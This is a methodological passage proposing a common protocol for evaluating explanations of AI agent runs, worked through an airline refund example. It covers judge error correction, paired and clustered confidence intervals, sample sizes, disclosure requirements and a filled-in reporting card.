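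A common protocol would need a fixed set of stored traces so that researchers can compare explanation approaches on the same runs. If each team ran the agents again, it would get different runs, and perhaps a different version of the model. A set for the whole field would also need runs from benchmarks such as GAIA and SWE-bench, because an approach that works for short customer conversations may not work for long programming sessions.

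Developers could also optimise for a fixed public set by training a model on its traces or adjusting the model's explanations to suit the judge. An independent evaluator can make this harder by keeping some runs private and replacing them regularly. If an approach does much better on the public runs than on comparable private ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the public set. Staff accuracy is harder to inflate than a judge's ratings, but an explanation could still push staff towards whichever refund is most common in the test.

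### Equal conditions and six scores

The same model writes both the report and the narrative, and it receives the full trace each time. Each approach has a budget of $0.20 per run. Direct prompting needs only one call, so the rest of its budget can go toward generating several drafts and choosing among them. The airline should also publish the result for a single draft, because many companies would use only one.

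Another group of staff works from the raw log alone. Without this group, the airline could compare reports with narratives, but could not tell whether either is better than the log it already has.

Some attempts to write an explanation will fail. Vineis and colleagues left these failures out of their quality ratings. That makes sense for comparing finished narratives, but complaints staff still have to make a decision when there is no narrative. In the airline's test, they would use the raw log for that run, and their decision would count towards the narrative's score. The airline would also count failures on the first attempt, since a live service may not have time to try again.

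The protocol keeps six scores apart:

| Score | What the team measures |
|---|---|
| Record completeness | Share of the events recorded by a reference harness that are also in the log |
| Supported claims | Share of the explanation's claims that the trace supports |
| Omitted events | Share of explanations that leave out an event the reader needs, such as a fee waiver |
| Localization | Share of failed runs in which the reader names the labelled step |
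| Reader performance | Correct decisions, counted separately for correct and failed runs |
| Cost | Spending on models, and time spent by readers and labellers |

Averaging the six scores would let a narrative's low cost and many supported claims offset a missing waiver. Separate scores also help locate problems. If the log is complete but explanations often omit events, the airline should change how it writes them. If the explanations are good but staff still make wrong decisions, the layout or the training may be the problem.

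To score omissions, two people list the important events in each run before they see any explanation. Otherwise they might base the list on what the first explanation includes.

### Correcting the judge's error rate

Checking every explanation against that list takes time, so the airline uses an LLM judge to flag explanations that omit a listed event. The judge flags 38 of the 100 narratives and 17 of the 100 reports. These counts are estimates, because the judge misses some omissions and flags some complete explanations.

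Sensitivity is the share of explanations with an omission that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of complete explanations that it leaves unflagged. If θ is the true omission rate, the judge's observed rate is

observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term covers the omissions that the judge catches, and the second covers its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

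*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using the formula for results from LLM judges, together with a confidence interval, and proposes a way to divide up the human labelling that narrows the interval.

To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a random sample of 100 narratives and 100 reports from other runs:

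| | With an omission | Correctly flagged | Complete | Wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives | 30 | 24 | 70 | 14 | 80% | 80% |
| Reports | 20 | 16 | 80 | 1 | 80% | 98.75% |
| Both together | 50 | 40 | 150 | 15 | 80% | 90% |

The corrected rates are:

- **Narratives:** (0.38 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 30%
- **Reports:** (0.17 + 0.9875 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.9875 − 1) = 0.1575 / 0.7875 = 20%

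The correction reduces the gap between the two approaches from 21 points to 10, because the judge raises most of its false alarms on narratives. If the airline had used a single specificity, pooled across narratives and reports, it would have calculated 40% for narratives and 10% for reports. That 30-point gap is further from the truth than the uncorrected gap of 21 points.

A judge's error rate can vary this much in practice. The judge that Vineis and colleagues used wrongly rejected a far larger share of direct narratives than of narratives from their pipeline. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items are in a catalogue, the judge's error rate was 2.3% for the MovieLens catalogue and 21.8% for Amazon's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a team can in principle reuse the same labels for several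 models, but only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them. That assumption is risky when the models' explanations are in different formats.

The correction also needs enough labels of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled items from outside the MovieLens catalogue to estimate specificity, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

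*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about 20% of the problems in runs by agents that handle transactions. If a judge with that sensitivity flagged 2% of runs and never raised a false alarm, the corrected rate would be 10%. But in one batch the judge reported no problems, and that result can't be corrected because the batch might have had none or the judge might have missed them all.

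The corrected rates need intervals that include uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that decides whether comments on scientific papers are similar. Measured against human labels, the judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 (87%) and a specificity of 91/94 (97%). The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and reapplying the correction formula. They acknowledge assuming, without testing, that the judge is equally accurate on pairs of human comments, which the labelled set did not include.

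For the airline, approximate 95% intervals run from 9% to 51% for narratives and from 9% to 31% for reports, even if all the runs are independent. The airline therefore can't tell from omissions alone which approach is better. With only 100 test explanations of each kind, people could have labelled them all, which would have been more precise. Using the judge starts to save work when there are thousands of explanations to score.

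### Choosing and labelling the sample

The way a team picks explanations for labelling can distort its estimate of the judge's sensitivity. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to sample from every category the judge uses and to include cases it did not flag, so that they can find the ones it missed. This is good advice, but it produces a sample that is not random.

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 explanations. People then check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged explanations, and find omissions in 40 of the flagged ones and 5 of the unflagged ones. In this sample, the judge flagged 40 of the 45 explanations with omissions, or 89%. But the sample includes half of all flagged explanations and only one in 18 of the unflagged ones. Scaling up to all 1,000 gives an estimated 80 flagged and 90 unflagged explanations with omissions, so the judge's estimated sensitivity is 80/170, or 47%.

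The labellers should not know what the judge decided. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have made people more likely to agree with it. The check for this bias had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, so it could not rule the bias out. Dubois and colleagues also recommend using several labellers for subjective qualities such as tone, and repeating the validation whenever the team changes the judge's model. The calculation above is a reason to choose the size of the validation set by the width of the interval the team needs, with particular attention to the rarer kind of label.

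### Paired intervals and the number of runs

For the main score, two members of staff decide each case. One reads the report and the other reads the narrative. Everyone uses both approaches during the test, but nobody sees the same run twice. The results for the 100 runs are:

| | Correct with the narrative | Wrong with the narrative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct with the report** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
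| **Wrong with the report** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The report leads by 10 points, 80% to 70%. Only the 20 runs with different outcomes affect this lead. If b is the number of runs in which only the report led to a correct decision, c is the number in which only the narrative did, and n is the number of runs, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(20 − 1) / 100 = 4.4 points

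The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.5 to 18.5 points. If the airline treated the two sets of decisions as unrelated instead of paired, the interval would be −1.9 to 21.9 points.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent of one another, but each task produced four of them. If a task has a confusing fare rule, the report may help with all four. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by

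1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is how strongly the differences within a task resemble each other. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the variance rises by a factor of 1.6, and the interval becomes −0.8 to 20.8 points. It now includes zero, so the airline has encouraging evidence for the report, but not enough to settle the matter.

Vineis and colleagues handled clustering without assuming a value for ρ. If two approaches were equally good, swapping their scores on all the runs of a question should make no systematic difference. Their 12 questions allow 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of swaps, so they could calculate the result for every one and see how unusual the real result was. With 25 tasks, there are about 34 million combinations, and a computer can test a random sample of them. Repeated decisions by the same staff member can also be related, so the analysis should account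 for who read each explanation.

The airline could have worked out how many runs it needed before starting. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of independent runs is

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

where D is the share of runs on which the two approaches lead to different outcomes. For a difference of 10 points:

| Runs with different outcomes | Independent runs needed | With four runs per task and ρ = 0.2 |
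|---|---|---|
| 15% | 116 | 188 (47 tasks) |
| 20% | 155 | 248 (62 tasks) |
| 40% | 312 | 500 (125 tasks) |

At 20%, the airline's 100 clustered runs had only about a 42% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference. Adding tasks helps more than repeating the same ones. With one run per task, 155 runs would be enough.

The airline can treat the first 100 runs as a pilot and use 248 new ones for the real test. It should not keep adding runs until the interval excludes zero, because checking repeatedly makes a false positive more likely.

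The obvious objection to this protocol is its cost. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard averaged about $1.84 each, so 248 runs would cost around $460. If staff need an average of five minutes per case for each of the report, the narrative and the raw log, testing all three takes 62 hours. Staff time is therefore likely to cost more than the runs. A team could use a validated judge to drop weak approaches early and have staff test only the best two. Sharing the frozen traces would also reduce the cost, because only one team has to produce them.

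Kirgis and colleagues think reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing extra runs. That may be true for finding faults in a benchmark, but a few logs aren't enough to measure a 10-point difference between two explanations. A small team can still publish a small study if it reports the uncertainty interval and doesn't present an unclear result as evidence that the approaches are equally good.

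### What to publish

Papers often leave out details that another team would need. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored 12 benchmark papers, eight of them about agents. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models. Seven described their scaffold and tools only in part, and the eighth, the paper on SWE-bench, scored zero on this point. The same seven did not identify the exact software environment by its digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the software does. The study was a pilot with a small sample, but a team could record these basic facts automatically.

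Other templates from 2026 suggest what a common protocol could require. *Evaluation Cards* asks for the settings actually used, including random seeds and tool configurations, and for complete logs with failures and retries, so that an outsider can reconstruct the runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) links each disclosure to a problem it should reveal and the minimum evidence required. For example, a paper must list the points where people stepped in, to reveal hidden human labour. Of the 24 research systems it examined, 88% met that requirement.

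*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests reporting confidence intervals, the judge's prompts, how well its verdicts agree with people's, and how much they change when the prompt changes. It also suggests including trace summaries and representative failures. These are quick to read, but the researchers choose which failures count as representative, so readers still need the full traces.

For a study of explanations, the release should also contain every explanation, the list of events that mattered in each run, the human labels, and all failed generations. Someone who disagrees that the waiver mattered could then change the list and recalculate the scores.

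Chaduvula and colleagues propose a format for publishing a single explanation, which they call the Minimal Explanation Packet. It combines the explanation with its evidence and some signs of its reliability. One of their own examples is an airline booking. For the invented run with the $90 charge, a packet might contain:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation artifact | A short account stating that the agent received the fee waiver at step 3 but still charged $90 instead of $30 |
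| Linked evidence and context | The customer's request, the tool outputs from steps 2 to 4, the quote at step 5, and the charge sent to the rebooking tool at step 6 |
| Verification signals | A rubric flag for state tracking, and the result of 20 reruns of step 5, in which the agent quoted $90 17 times |

The artifact can also be a diagram or a set of attribution scores, so the format does not favour one type of explanation. A staff member can stop after the first part, while an auditor can follow the evidence. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest judging the result by whether it covers the whole run, links to observable evidence, shows signs of reliability, and supports debugging and oversight.

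They used the packet's parts to organise their own analysis but did not test whether packets help readers. A packet can also look more reliable than it is, since a rubric flag from an unvalidated judge may be wrong. The packet would be more useful if each flag came with the judge's sensitivity and specificity. For long runs, they suggest checking separate sections of the trace, but this could miss an error whose parts fall into different sections, such as a waiver at step 3 that the agent ignores at step 50.

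Companies cannot publish every customer's trace, but the airline could release its benchmark traces in full and let an independent evaluator apply the same protocol to real complaints. If the approaches rank in the same order on both sets, outsiders have some reason to trust the private result. For any redacted trace, the airline should state which steps it changed and what kind of information it removed. It should also rescore the explanations using the redacted traces, because other teams can only reproduce results from the version they receive.

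### Who would have to act

Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis is not yet standard practice because it takes time and money to do well, and because evaluators face few consequences for skipping it. They recommend six actions. Two would lower the cost: log formats that work across different tools, and software that handles an analysis from start to finish and comes with validated rubrics. The others are redaction with controlled access, a public registry of known problems with each benchmark, log analysis as an expected part of every major release, and a larger role for deployers. They list actions rather than assigning them, but most fit one of the four groups they address:

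| Group | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Benchmark creators | Release logs with the benchmark, ask deployers which failures matter, and keep the list of known faults up to date |
| Model developers | Give access to the logs behind the scores they announce for a new model |
| Independent evaluators | Examine restricted logs, choose the questions and refine the rubrics themselves, and report new faults to the registry |
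| Deployers | State which failures are unacceptable in their business and how much risk they can tolerate |

The registry would have helped with τ-bench Airline, where two teams separately searched the same 50 tasks for faults. It would also put some pressure on benchmark creators, since anyone could see which faults they had left uncorrected.

A common protocol could come too early, while researchers are still finding out which explanations work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the variety of log analysis tools and formats is useful for now, because it helps the field avoid settling on a poor one. In the meantime, they want tools to be able to exchange logs. By the same reasoning, a protocol can specify what a study has to report without prescribing what an explanation should look like. It should also have a version number, so that researchers can replace a bad score and still interpret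 older results.

### A completed reporting card

This is the card for the airline's first 100 runs:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protocol version | 1.0 |
| Reader and decision | Complaints staff, deciding how much the airline owes a customer |
| Main score, chosen in advance | Correct refund decisions; a 10-point difference would justify a change |
| Runs | 25 τ-bench airline and retail tasks, four agents, one run each; 50 correct runs, 35 natural failures, 15 planted faults |
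| Conditions | Same full trace and model for both approaches; up to $0.20 per run |
| Record completeness | 96% of events, checked against a reference harness |
| Supported claims | Report 94%, narrative 88%; two people checked 20 explanations of each kind |
| Explanations with an omitted event | Report 20% (95% interval 9% to 31%), narrative 30% (9% to 51%); corrected for judge error, not adjusted for clustering |
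| Judge | Sensitivity 80% for both; specificity 98.75% for reports and 80% for narratives; based on 200 human labels made without seeing the judge's verdicts |
| Exact step found, natural failures | Report 19 of 35, narrative 12 of 35 |
| Exact step found, planted faults | Report 12 of 15, narrative 10 of 15 |
| Correct decisions, failed runs | Report 36 of 50, narrative 27 of 50 |
| Correct decisions, correct runs | Report 44 of 50, narrative 43 of 50 |
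| Correct decisions, all runs | Report 80%, narrative 70%; difference 10 points (95% interval −0.8 to 20.8, paired by run and adjusted for clustering by task) |
| Raw log alone | 66% correct decisions |
| Average reading time | Report 4 minutes, narrative 3 minutes, raw log 8 minutes |
| Model spending per run | Report $0.18, narrative $0.17 |
| Failed generations | Report none; narrative 9 on the first attempt, none after three attempts |
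| Published material | Traces, prompts, settings, explanations, failed attempts, event lists, labels and staff decisions |
| Redactions | One agent's full reasoning, because its provider supplies only a summary |
| Known weaknesses | Simulated customers, few tasks, and staff who knew they were taking part in a test |
| Decision | No change yet; repeat the comparison on 248 new runs from 62 tasks |
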